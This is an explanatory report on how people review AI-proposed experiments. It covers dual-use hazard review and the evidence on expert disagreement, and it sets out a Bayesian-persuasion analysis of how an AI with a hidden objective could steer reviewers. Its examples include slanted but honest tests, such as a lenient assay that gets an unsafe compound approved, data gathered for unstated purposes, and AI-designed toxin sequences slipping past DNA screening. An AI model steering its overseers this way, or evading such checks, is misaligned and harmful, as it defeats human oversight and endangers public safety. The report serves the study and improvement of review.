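# Human review of AI-proposed experiments for hazards and hidden steering

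## What is a reviewer of AI-proposed experiments asked to find?

An experiment is AI-proposed if an AI system supplied its question or design, or chose it over alternatives, and a person must approve it before anyone runs it. The reviewer is the person who makes that decision, such as a laboratory's lead scientist or a member of a university's biosafety committee. A proposal normally comes with a rationale, which gives the reasons for doing this experiment and not another.

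Reviewers have always had to check whether the science is sound. When an AI proposes the experiment, they may also need to check whether the work or what it would reveal is dangerous, and whether the experiment is meant to steer the people who read the result or to gather information for a purpose the proposal leaves out.

### The research cycle and the moment of approval

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes research as a loop. Scientists start with data and form several theories that could each explain it. They then design an experiment whose result should favour one theory over the others. If the experiment is approved, they run it, add the result to the data and begin again.

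There is a standard way to put a number on how good a choice of experiment is. Expected information gain is the average reduction in uncertainty that an experiment's result will bring, measured in bits:

expected information gain = H(T) − average over results r of H(T | r)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about which theory T is true before the experiment, and H(T | r) is the uncertainty that remains after result r. For example, a baker with four equally likely explanations for a flat loaf (old yeast, a cold kitchen, too much salt, or hard water) has two bits of uncertainty. A test that rules out two of the four whatever its result yields one bit of information. A test of the yeast alone yields about 0.81 bits on average, because three times out of four it leaves three explanations possible. A test that would come out the same under all four explanations yields nothing.

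That number doesn't account for harm or for who profits from the answer, so an experiment that would teach people how to do damage can score as well as any other.

Machines were choosing experiments long before language models. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes Adam, a robot built in the 2000s to study yeast genes. Adam stored its background knowledge and competing hypotheses as logical statements, chose experiments to distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them itself and revised the hypotheses' probabilities. Because the hypotheses were explicit, a person could in principle look up the alternatives to each experiment. That is much harder with a system that drafts its ideas in prose and may have considered options it never wrote down.

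A scientist who thinks up an experiment compares it with others before deciding to run it. A reviewer of an AI-proposed experiment sees it after the choice has been made, and has to reconstruct that comparison from the rationale.

### What AI systems propose now

The systems in use differ mainly in how much they leave for a person to decide. King distinguishes self-driving laboratories, which select, run and analyse physical experiments within a fixed domain, from what he calls AI Scientists, which also form and revise hypotheses. In looser everyday use, an AI scientist system is an AI agent that forms hypotheses, plans experiments and analyses results with little human help.

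Two of these systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press notice for the two papers, both generate hypotheses, propose experiments to test them, interpret the results and refine the hypotheses. Co-Scientist suggested drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia that showed promise in cell lines. Robin searched for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) credits Robin with the original idea, the experimental strategy and the follow-up experiments. People did the bench work, and both teams insist that a scientist would always be in the loop. Review is most likely to work in this arrangement, because somebody has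 to read each proposal to carry it out. Both systems ran on models more than a year old at publication, so neither shows how sophisticated a current model's proposals would be.

The volume can be far greater. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory and set it to make a test protein more cheaply, using cell extracts instead of living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the model designed 29,527 reaction mixtures in six months, or roughly 160 a day, and cut the cost per gram by 40 per cent compared with the best earlier result. Nobody could have reviewed each mixture carefully. Instead, software checked whether every design was valid and the equipment could run it. The checks covered plate layout, controls, replicates and permitted volumes.

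People still made decisions at other points in that project. They chose the protein and the goal, and they prepared and loaded the reagents. They also acted on the laboratory notebook that GPT-5 kept. After early entries pointed to large variation between replicates, the staff reformulated several stock solutions. GPT-5 requested new reagents in the notebook so often that the team had it rank its requests, then bought the ones on the market. Most of the enzymes it requested were left out because no supplier sold them. This was a sensible way to proceed with a harmless fluorescent protein as the target, but the closest people came to deciding whether an experiment should be done was deciding which reagents to buy, and that depended largely on what was available.

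AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, goes further. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, the preprint of the work, describe a user typing a request in ordinary language and a team of AI agents doing the rest:

- A planning agent drafts procedures with the help of another that searches the literature, and drops any for which the reagents are not in stock.
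- A programming agent turns the procedure into instrument code.
- A further agent schedules the run, executes it and reports back.
- The planning agent decides whether the result is good enough. If it isn't, a hypothesis agent suggests what to change and the cycle repeats.

One request was for DNA synthesis with the highest possible yield and, as a second priority, the shortest time. The agents compared two washing buffers, added a surfactant, and raised the concentrations of the enzyme, its cofactor and the DNA building blocks. Yield per step rose from 93 to 98 per cent. They then tried shorter reactions but stopped when the yield fell. Wu and colleagues stress that no person had set out the options beforehand, and that agents may find variables that experts would overlook. A reviewer's approval of the request would therefore not have covered any of these specific choices.

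*Nature* published the finished study on 4 November 2026. 江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, a report for China Science Daily, says the longest demonstration took 11,382 hardware operations to write a digital file into DNA and read it back without error. EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026) describes the human role as maintenance, such as restocking. This slightly oversimplifies the human role. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people also built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, stepped in when equipment failed and interpreted some of the results. The work involved only nucleic acids and did not manipulate cells or animals.

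Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist whom Turner quotes from *Nature*'s news coverage, thinks the laboratory has too little human oversight: "You set up this operation, and then you’re not in the loop." Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, answered that such a laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit points where a person authorises the work and a way to monitor and pause it. Chen seems to concede most of Lucks's point by describing what ought to be added. AutoDNA does test its instrument code in a simulation before running it, which might catch, in Turner's example, an attempt to take a measurement before the sample is in the instrument. The simulation doesn't test whether the experiment is a good idea. Turner also quotes a commentary on the study in which James Zou called for screening proposed experiments before anyone conducts them.

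Other laboratories leave more of the choice to people. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes new materials, an AI agent interprets results and proposes the next round, while people set the direction and decide what to test. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) recounts that the team still had to correct a prominent 2023 paper after outsiders questioned whether its materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. Human direction did not prevent this ordinary scientific mistake, and a deliberately hidden one would be harder to find.

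### Scientist AI

In a 2025 research plan, Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose a different division of labour. Their Scientist AI, which is nearly the opposite of an "AI scientist" despite the similar name, is a design for a non-agentic system that would estimate probabilities and explain data, and is meant to have no goals of its own. One component would generate theories about the world, and another would answer questions by averaging over those theories. In research, the system would propose informative experiments and people would perform or simulate them, so human review would be one of the checks before an experiment is carried out.

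A dedicated experiment generator would propose the experiments. To train it, the system repeatedly picks a candidate experiment, samples a theory according to its current probability, and simulates the result that theory predicts. A neural network learns from these simulations to estimate each experiment's expected information gain. The generator then learns to propose experiments with higher expected gain more often. Because it samples experiments rather than always returning the highest-scoring one, a reviewer could in principle ask for twenty proposals and compare them.

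Information gain does not account for danger, so Bengio and colleagues add a guardrail, a separate check that blocks an output when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a set limit. The Scientist AI itself would serve as the guardrail by estimating the chance that an experiment violates some plausible reading of a safety rule. The paper gives the job of screening out dangerous or unethical experiments to this guardrail rather than to the scientist at the bench, who would see only those that passed. Bengio and colleagues argue that their training method disfavours hidden goals, though they want more research on the question. They also warn that a system designing real experiments must be kept from tampering with the sources of its information.

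### Danger, steering and unstated questions

All the problems below can be present even when every step of an experiment is carried out correctly and every number is reported as measured. King argues that science suits AI well partly because the physical world doesn't try to deceive anyone, even though measurements can be noisy and theories incomplete. That is true, but it is a reason to trust the result of an experiment, not the choice of which experiment to run or the reasons given for running it.

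**Danger** is the most familiar thing a reviewer is asked to find. The work itself can be hazardous, as when a proposal calls for heating a sealed glass jar, which may burst. What people learn from the work can also be hazardous. A test of how long different bicycle locks resist cutting also shows thieves which locks are easiest to cut. Biologists call the serious version dual-use research of concern, meaning research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or products that someone could misapply, with little or no change, to do serious harm.

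Much of the evidence is in the text of the proposal, which names the materials, quantities and procedure. The rest is in the possible results, so the reviewer has to imagine each outcome and ask what a malicious reader could do with it. Experts reading the same text often disagree about this. Sometimes neither the text nor the possible results are enough, because a dangerous procedure can be split into steps that each look harmless, and the danger is visible only when the steps are read as a series.

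Hidden steering is harder to see in a proposal than a hazard is. It means choosing or presenting experiments so that people move towards beliefs or actions that serve a hidden objective, which is an aim that influences which experiments a system proposes but that the proposal does not state. Suppose a system has the hidden objective of promoting a new fertiliser, and proposes a trial that compares it with no fertiliser. The trial is fair and the new product works, so the farmer switches to it from a cheaper brand, even though the trial did not compare the two.

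Every line of the proposal for that trial could be accurate, so a reviewer would have to notice the comparison it leaves out. Even that omission is weak evidence. People often leave out comparisons because of cost or because they didn't think of them, and a reviewer can't tell from one omission whether the reason was a hidden objective. Ten trials that each omit the comparison most likely to reflect badly on the same product would be much more suspicious. The rationale is also worth checking, since a proposal can steer by emphasis, but people with no hidden objective also tend to write accurate, slightly enthusiastic rationales.

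**Gathering information for an unstated purpose** concerns the questions a result would help answer besides the one stated in the proposal. For example, an office canteen that tries out two lunch menus and records each choice by name and time will learn which menu people prefer, but also when each desk is empty.

A reviewer can look for unstated questions by listing what the possible results would show besides the stated answer. Nearly every experiment produces more information than its stated question requires, so it is easy to find an unstated question but harder to find a purpose behind it. Comparing the design with alternatives that were not proposed also helps. If counting plates could have settled the matter in the canteen, the reviewer can ask why the design needed names, though there may be an innocent reason. Looking at a series of experiments can matter even more, because a month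 of lunch records reveals much more about a person's habits than a single day's.

The proposal text that reviewers normally receive is therefore most useful for finding hazards and least useful for detecting hidden steering. Some of the other evidence already exists. Co-Scientist, for instance, ranks its hypotheses against each other in repeated tournaments (Google DeepMind, 2026), so a reviewer could in principle ask to see the losing ideas. The GPT-5 project produced a long series of designs with accompanying notebook entries. Such records can still mislead reviewers because they contain only the alternatives that the system generated, and a system with a hidden objective might never have generated those that conflicted with that objective.

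### Who reviews today

Most writing on automated research gives people a role in the process but doesn't specify what they should look for. The roadmap described in R&D World's *The self-driving lab* calls for human checkpoints at every transition between designing, building, testing and learning. People would keep final authority over hypotheses and oversee compliance with biosafety rules. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026), scientists choose which experiments to pursue, while AI keeps the record that links each result to its hypothesis. Neither arrangement includes guidance on how to recognise a bad proposal that looks like a good one.

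In practice the lead scientist decides first, mostly on whether an experiment is sound, affordable and likely to teach the group something. The job doesn't formally include looking for steering or odd requests for data, although the lead scientist is the reviewer best placed to notice them, because they know the field's usual comparisons and see one proposal after another.

Biosafety committees have a narrower task, which is to look for hazards in the work. In the United States, they follow National Institutes of Health guidelines to assess the containment level, facilities, procedures and staff training for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. A committee also tends to approve a protocol that covers many experiments, so it may never see the individual designs that an AI system produces under that protocol, let alone the ones the system didn't choose.

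Funders ask whether a research question is important and the method is rigorous, usually long before anyone has designed the experiments. Some must also consider dual-use risk. The US government's May 2024 policy required the lead scientist to assess the risk first, an institutional body to review that assessment, and the funding agency to approve a plan for managing the risk. A year later, a presidential order called for the policy to be revised or replaced.

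Some reviewers are assigned to look for hazards, however well or badly they do it, but none are assigned to look for hidden steering. Peer reviewers look for missing controls, and conflict-of-interest rules require researchers to disclose their financial interests, but disclosure forms have no place to report the aims of the software that suggested the study. Ethics committees come closest to checking for unstated purposes, since they ask what researchers will collect from human participants and why, but they don't review experiments on yeast or enzymes.

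## How well do experts recognise dual-use dangers in a written proposal?

Institutions already assign people to look for hazards, so there are decades of rules and some evidence on dual-use review. The evidence isn't very reassuring, because experienced reviewers who read the same proposal often disagree about how dangerous it is. In the most detailed study of such reviewers, there was no way to tell who was right.

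### The US definition and what replaced it

Almost anything in biology could help somebody do harm, so the label "dual-use" alone does little to narrow down which research is a concern. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, recounts how a US advisory board responded in 2007 by proposing a narrower category, dual-use research of concern. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, give the US government's 2024 definition. It covers only misuse that people can reasonably anticipate "based on current understanding", that would need at most minor modification, and that would pose a significant threat, for example to public health, crops, animals, the environment or national security.

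The wording gives no numerical thresholds. A reviewer has to decide what counts as reasonable, minor and significant, and guess what a stranger with bad intentions could do.

Reviewers can avoid much of that guessing by using lists. A 2003 report from the US National Academies named seven kinds of experiment that deserved a security review, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. Later US rules required a formal review only for work that matched official lists of agents, toxins and experimental outcomes. Two people who apply the same list should usually reach the same answer quickly. But a list doesn't cover dangers its writers didn't think of. For this reason, the 2024 policy encouraged institutions to stay vigilant about unlisted work, without requiring them to review it.

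The presidential order of May 2025 overtook the planned implementation of the 2024 policy (Zhang, 2026, *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*). On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) issued a *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which replaces the 2024 policy and the earlier ones from 2012, 2014 and 2017.

The change removed the list of pathogens but left a list of seven outcomes, so officials are about half right to describe it as a move from lists to risk. A "biological agent" can now be any microorganism, or any component of one, that can cause disease or various other kinds of harm. The seven outcomes include making an agent more harmful, helping it spread, making it resist treatment and bringing back an extinct one. Most of this list closely resembles the one from 2003.

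Federal agencies may no longer fund "dangerous gain-of-function research". This is research with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes, and that could have significant negative consequences for society, such as the release of hazardous information. If research only has the potential to lead to such an outcome, agencies may fund it after an independent federal body reviews it.

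Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must decide whether the work might qualify and attest to the answer in writing. If it might, the scientist and an institutional panel of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences weigh the risks and benefits. The funding agency checks the attestations for every proposal it is considering, and can catch cases that the scientist and institution missed. The federal body may also audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. Researchers who fail to recognise and report dangerous research can lose federal life science funding for up to five years, even if they did not anticipate the danger.

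Much of this system did not yet exist in early December 2026. The federal body was due by 18 October. Guidance from the funding agencies was due by 17 November, but no agency appeared to have published any. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their panels. Research that agencies suspended under the 2025 order stays suspended until the guidance and the review bodies are in place.

Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), research "has the potential" for a dangerous outcome if people with relevant expertise would generally expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". The office presents the policy as "a single, clear standard" in place of several subjective ones. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, warns in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*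 (2026) that the policy could turn out too lax or too strict in practice. Lipsitch seems closer to the truth, because the standard is clear only to the extent that experts' expectations are consistent.

The rules for biosafety committees may change too. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the agency's guidelines on recombinant and synthetic genetic material with a policy that covers all biohazards. Comments closed on 19 October.

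### Eighteen experts and four student projects

Greene, Alexanian and Palmer set out to measure how consistent expert judgement is. They recruited 18 people with experience of reviewing biological risks, and 49 students who had recently taken part in iGEM, an international competition in which teams, mostly of undergraduates, spend a summer on a synthetic biology project. Between July and November 2021 the participants assessed up to four real projects from past competitions:

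- using insects to carry a virus to crops, where it would protect them against bacterial infection
- building proteins from components that living things don't normally use
- improving a fungus that kills cockroaches
- engineering bacteria to make psilocybin, a hallucinogen that researchers are studying as a treatment for mental illness.

All four fell outside the official lists, so the rules at the time would not have required a review. A separate group of experts had helped choose them as worrying enough to merit a review, but varied enough that reviewers would probably judge them differently.

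Participants read a packet of four to eight pages on each project, condensed from the team's safety form. The packet left out iGEM's assessment of the risks. Participants then answered questions, adapted from the government's 2014 guidance for institutions, about the possible harms and benefits, and rated the overall risk from 1 to 5. Last, they chose which of eight measures to recommend, ranging from more training to stopping the project.

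The experts disagreed widely. On two of the projects, their ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Before seeing any project, they had estimated how much of today's synthetic biology could be dual-use research of concern, and their answers ranged from 3 to 100 per cent.

Two randomly chosen experts who had assessed the same project agreed on about 60 per cent of the eight measures, which is only slightly better than chance. The experts endorsed 2.43 measures per project on average, and two people ticking boxes at random at that rate would agree about 58 per cent of the time. Agreement was 81 per cent on whether to modify or stop a project, largely because few experts wanted to do either, and 53 per cent on the other six measures.

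Greene and colleagues expected the experts' ratings to vary less than the students', because experts share a body of knowledge, but found no evidence that they did. Eighteen experts are too few to rule out a modest difference. On average, the experts saw less risk in the projects, rating them 2.32 against the students' 2.93. The widest gap was over psilocybin, which the experts rated 1.80 and the students 3.50. Part of that gap may come from disagreement about whether making an illegal drug counts as a dual-use problem, which a line in the instructions could have settled.

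The students rated each project twice, once right after reading about it and again after working through the guided questions. Their average rating didn't change, though some students may have become more worried and others less, which would cancel out in the average. The experts gave only one rating, so nobody knows whether the questions would have changed their ratings. Even so, this is discouraging for anyone who hopes a more thorough form will make reviewers notice more.

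The reviewers' ratings can be roughly compared with an outside judgment for one project, the cockroach fungus. iGEM regards it as a near miss and added rules about that kind of work in 2019. Yet the project received the lowest average risk rating of the four, including just 1.60 from the experts, and no expert would have stopped it. Perhaps iGEM overestimated the risk or the reviewers underestimated it.

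### The chance that a panel contains no objector

Institutions usually review dual-use risks in panels, partly so that one member can notice what the others overlook. Greene and colleagues used their results to estimate how often no one on a panel would want to stop a given project.

Two of the eight experts who judged the insect project would have stopped it. Suppose that a quarter of all experts feel the same way. Each randomly chosen panel member then has a three-in-four chance of being willing to let the project continue, and the chance that all five members are willing is:

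(1 − 2/8)⁵ = 0.75⁵ ≈ 23.7 per cent

One expert in eight would have stopped the psilocybin project, which gives:

(1 − 1/8)⁵ = 0.875⁵ ≈ 51.3 per cent

So nearly a quarter of five-person panels would have no member who wanted to stop the insect project, and about half would have none who wanted to stop the psilocybin one. The 2026 policy keeps five as the minimum panel size, so the calculation still applies.

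A panel that starts out in agreement is also unlikely to end up objecting, because discussion tends to make people who already agree more certain. Greene and colleagues think this fits anecdotal reports that institutional panels approve nearly everything.

A panel with an objector may still approve the project. If five randomly chosen experts took a majority vote, they would stop the insect project only about 10 per cent of the time. Whether the project went ahead would then depend partly on which institution the team worked at.

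These percentages are less precise than they look, because one rests on the opinions of two people and the other on the opinion of one. If 10 per cent of experts would stop the insect project, 59 per cent of panels would have no objector, but if 40 per cent would stop it, the figure would fall to 8 per cent. Institutions can also choose panel members for their range of views rather than at random.

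The study probably overstates how much real reviewers disagree. Participants worked alone, and a discussion would have let them pool what they knew. The projects were borderline by design, since iGEM's rules exclude the most hazardous work and the selection left out projects that raised no concern. Reviewers would presumably agree more about proposals that were obviously dangerous or harmless. Participants also couldn't question the teams, and several wrote that they didn't have enough information to judge. However, the analysis reduced four possible answers about each measure to yes or no, which may have hidden some disagreement.

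A more basic limitation is that nobody knows which proposals the experts should have flagged. Without knowing that, we can't calculate their hit rate (the share of proposals that should be stopped that they flag) or their false-alarm rate (the share of proposals that should go ahead that they flag by mistake). Two of the eight experts flagged the insect project, so either six missed a real danger or two raised a false alarm. The results are good evidence that reviewers apply inconsistent standards, but they don't show how often reviewers miss a real danger.

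### How rarely anyone raises a concern

The participants in that study had agreed to look for danger. In an ordinary laboratory, someone first has to think to ask whether the work could be dangerous, and under the US rules that person is usually the lead scientist.

Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, surveyed 127 life scientists at a prestigious US university in early 2022, all from laboratories that directly manipulate genetic material. Seventy per cent had received training on laboratory accidents, but only 13 per cent on deliberate misuse and 7 per cent on the release of information that others could use to do harm. Most of those below faculty rank had never or almost never considered either of these last two risks in their own laboratory. Only one of the 24 non-faculty scientists who answered about deliberate misuse considered it as often as they thought a typical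 colleague should.

Some of this neglect may be reasonable. Most respondents worked with fairly low-risk organisms, and most thought carelessness in their laboratory could do little or no harm. The survey asked a separate group of about 35 people about each risk, so its percentages are rough.

Awareness seems to be higher where the danger is obvious. In *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, a study of scientists in Switzerland, people who worked with harmful infectious agents described security as a regular topic in their laboratories. Outside those laboratories, participants thought awareness was low, even among biosafety officers. This is a problem for anyone relying on scientists to notice unlisted dangers, because scientists seem most alert in the fields that the lists already cover.

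Formal review has turned up very little. Rappert collected figures from journals and funders:

| Reviewer | Period | Items reviewed | Flagged for dual-use concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals | after 2003 | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 |
| Nature Publishing Group | 2005–2008 | 74,000 biology submissions | 28, none rejected for this reason |
| Wellcome Trust, a British research funder | to the end of 2006 | grant proposals, total not given | 3 |
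| Wellcome Trust | 2009 to early 2014 | grant proposals, total not given | 2 |

Nature's journals flagged about one submission in 2,600. The experts in the iGEM study estimated, on average, that 46 per cent of current synthetic biology had the potential to be research of concern. These figures cover different fields and years, and the experts' estimate may be far too high. Greene and colleagues themselves suspect that most synthetic biology poses little or no such risk. Even so, it is hard to believe that both groups applied the same definition.

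Low numbers could mean that there was little to find. Scientists may also deal with some problems before any formal review. In a 2007 survey that Rappert cites, nearly one in six respondents had changed some part of their research because of worries about bioterrorism. Only 16 per cent of those invited completed the survey, and people who cared about the subject were probably more likely to respond.

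Rappert thinks the way reviewers work also explains much of the silence. They look at one experiment or manuscript at a time, and because science is cumulative, someone can nearly always argue that earlier work had already revealed the dangerous part. Reviewers rarely know much about what would-be attackers want or can do. They also tend to take the benefits of research for granted while asking for proof of the risks. Even careful reviewers can work this way, so better training alone probably wouldn't change it.

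Many journals weren't set up to look for dual-use dangers. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey answered by 155 editors of life science journals. Only 7.7 per cent of the journals had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts. One editor had handled papers that turned out to be dual-use without ever having heard the term.

Even a specialist board can struggle to settle on an answer. In late 2011, the US advisory board that had proposed the 2007 category recommended that two journals leave details out of papers on bird flu. It reversed itself in March 2012, citing new information about the risks and benefits. The vote on one of the papers was 12 to 6. It was sensible to change the decision in light of new evidence, but the reversal also suggests that the board's first answer depended heavily on the information it had been given.

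*Dual-Use Quickscan* (Vennis, Schaap and colleagues, 2021) describes a free online questionnaire that the Netherlands Biosecurity Office offers researchers to make self-review easier. It has fifteen yes, no or unknown questions about the organism, the knowledge the work will produce and the consequences of misuse. If every answer is no, a dual-use problem is unlikely but still possible. Vennis and colleagues recommend repeating the questionnaire during a project, since authorities have often discussed a study's dangers only when it was about to be published. Repetition also helps with unexpected results, such as the deadlier mouse virus that Australian researchers produced in 2001 while working on a contraceptive for rodents.

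### When an AI writes the proposal

The iGEM projects all came from human teams, and even then some reviewers felt lost without a chance to question them. When an AI system supplies the design, there may be no person who fully understands it. If a reviewer asks the lead scientist why the design uses one component and not another, the scientist may only be able to repeat the AI system's rationale. The AI system can answer any number of questions, but its answers come from the same source as the proposal, and the reviewer still has to judge whether they are right.

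The 2026 policy still puts responsibility on the lead scientist. The threat of losing federal funding for five years would give anyone a strong reason to read a proposal carefully, but it wouldn't give them the knowledge to understand it. A worried scientist could play it safe and refuse to sign for anything they can't explain, but that would mean giving up the unfamiliar ideas that make an AI system worth consulting.

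Checks against a list of known dangers also become weaker as designs move further from anything on the list. Many companies that make DNA to order check the orders for dangerous sequences. Pappas, in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*, reports that in 2025 Microsoft discovered that AI-generated sequences for toxic proteins could get past these checks, and software patches followed. A reviewer who works from a list of pathogens presumably has the same weakness.

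The new US policy improves on checking proposals against a list of pathogens, because a reviewer can ask whether a newly designed organism might spread more easily or resist treatment even though it wouldn't appear on any list. The policy also applies explicitly when someone proposes to create or modify a biological agent based on computational research. The computational work itself generally remains permitted, so the decisive review happens when a person asks to build the agent, which is a sensible stage at which to review an AI-proposed experiment.

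The drawback is that more now depends on open judgement, and Greene and colleagues found that experts disagreed when they had to rely on it. Their four projects were unusual in 2021 because no list covered them. Without a list of pathogens, many more reviews will be like theirs, although reviewers still have seven definite outcomes to check for.

A further problem is that the definition of "has the potential" is based on the outcome experts would expect, and excludes outcomes they would consider possible but highly unlikely. This works reasonably well when the experts know at least as much as the proposer. But an AI system might work out that a harmless-looking change would have a dangerous effect that no human expert knows about. The experts wouldn't expect the effect, so the research would pass even though they had applied the rule correctly. The older definition, which refers to current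 understanding, would probably have let the same proposal through.

Both versions also work best when the proposal stays the same after approval. An agent that redesigns its experiment after every run can move away from what the panel read. The 2026 policy requires lead scientists to evaluate their research continuously and halt it if it might become dangerous. But in a laboratory like AutoDNA, where agents choose the next variation, the scientist might learn about a change only after the equipment has carried it out. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* recommends that self-driving laboratories have stop conditions, fixed in advance, at which an experiment halts for review. This seems more realistic than expecting someone to watch every run, provided people can specify the right conditions for designs they haven't seen.

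Some AI-proposed experiments won't reach a review panel. The US policy encourages institutions without federal funding to follow it, but doesn't require them to. GovAI expects AI to bring more hobbyists, new companies and poorly resourced laboratories into advanced biology, many of them at the edges of the normal safety system. Most will mean no harm, but they will have less help in spotting potential harm in their experiments.

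Dual-use review also assumes that the proposer means well. Vennis and colleagues describe dual-use research as well-intended work that somebody else might misuse, and reviewers using the standard forms have to imagine that other person. Intent is hard to judge even when the proposer is human. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disrupted five attempts to use its models in ways that could have supported biological weapons development, and that the company found it difficult to determine intent when capable people hid their motives. Reviewers who consider only what outsiders might do with a result could overlook an AI system's hidden objective. They could correctly conclude that the result would be useless to terrorists and still approve an experiment that served the system's own aim.

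## How can an honestly run experiment steer the people who act on its result?

An AI system with a hidden objective could steer people toward a decision that serves that objective by proposing a harmless experiment, even if they run it properly. It wouldn't need to falsify anything, because whoever chooses a test also determines which results are possible and how convincing each one will be.

### The prosecutor and the judge

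Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out how much influence a person gains by choosing which test to run. In their model, a sender picks a test and a receiver acts on the result. The sender can gain from this choice even though the receiver sees which test the sender picked, knows what the sender wants, gets a truthful report of the result and updates their beliefs correctly.

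Their example is a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge. Both initially think the defendant is 30 per cent likely to be guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and so convicts if guilt is at least 50 per cent likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but must report everything the investigation finds.

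The judge knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30 per cent of the time. Under the investigation that suits the prosecutor best, the judge convicts 60 per cent of the time.

To see why, imagine 100 such defendants, 30 guilty and 70 innocent. The prosecutor gains nothing by clearing guilty people, so the best investigation incriminates all 30 of them. Each innocent person it also incriminates adds a conviction, provided the judge still trusts the finding enough to convict. The judge will do so until innocent people make up half of the incriminated group. The investigation can therefore incriminate 30 of the 70 innocent people, or three in seven:

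chance of guilt, given an incriminating finding = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

That makes 60 convictions, the most any investigation could produce. When people reason correctly, their average belief after seeing the evidence must equal their belief before it, which here is 0.3. The judge needs a belief of at least 0.5 to convict, and belief in the other cases can't fall below zero, so convictions can't exceed 0.3 / 0.5, or 60 per cent. If the judge required 90 per cent certainty, the maximum would be 0.3 / 0.9, or 33 per cent, and the prosecutor would gain very little by slanting the investigation.

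The model assumes that the sender can't distort or hide the result, which is fairly realistic when people run an AI-proposed experiment themselves. Their doing the bench work makes the result harder for the system to fake, but it also makes the result credible enough to act on. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender with more freedom to lie or conceal would never do better against a receiver who reasons correctly.

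A slanted test doesn't always benefit whoever commissions it. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist commissions a study to influence a politician, who can set a policy anywhere on a scale instead of choosing yes or no. The lobbyist does best with either a fully revealing study or no study, depending on how closely the two sides' preferences respond to the facts. Kamenica and Gentzkow admit that this is hard to square with the observation that industry-funded studies often favour industry. They suggest, among other explanations, that the intended audience may not be fully rational. Decisions about experiments are usually more like the judge's, since a laboratory either goes ahead or doesn't.

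### The same numbers in a laboratory

Suppose that reviewers will scale up production of a new compound if it is at least 50 per cent likely to be safe, and that 30 per cent of similar compounds are safe. An AI system has the hidden objective of getting the compound made. It proposes a laboratory test that passes every safe compound and three in seven unsafe ones.

The compound passes 60 per cent of the time. If it passes, it is 50 per cent likely to be safe, so the reviewers scale it up. The AI could truthfully write in its rationale that the assay never rejects a safe compound, so a failure proves a compound unsafe.

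Expected information gain shows that this lenient assay is a weak test. Before the test, the uncertainty about whether the compound is safe is 0.881 bits. A pass leaves one full bit of uncertainty and a failure leaves none, so the gain is:

0.881 − (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0) = 0.281 bits

A decisive test, which passes every safe compound and no unsafe ones, would yield the full 0.881 bits. If both tests are available and cost about the same, a reviewer who compares them has good reason to ask why the system proposed the lenient one.

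The comparison is less helpful between two imperfect tests. Imagine a strict assay that fails every unsafe compound but passes only 46 per cent of safe ones. It also yields about 0.28 bits, yet it leads to very different decisions. For every 100 compounds:

| Test | Information gain (bits) | Compounds scaled up | Unsafe ones among them | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
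| Lenient assay | 0.28 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Strict assay | 0.28 | 14 | 0 | 84 |
| Decisive test | 0.88 | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The lenient assay gives the reviewers real information, but they make no more correct decisions than if they had rejected every compound untested. All the benefit goes to whoever wanted the compound made. Reviewers who rank proposals only by information gain would miss this.

There is a more demanding way to compare tests, named after the statistician David Blackwell. One test is more informative than another in Blackwell's sense if it is at least as useful to every decision-maker, whatever is at stake for them. Jiang (2024), in *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender*, gives the condition for tests with two outcomes. If p is the share of safe compounds that pass and q is the share of unsafe ones that pass, test 1 is more informative than test 2 when both of these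 hold:

q₁ / p₁ ≤ q₂ / p₂

(1 − p₁) / (1 − q₁) ≤ (1 − p₂) / (1 − q₂)

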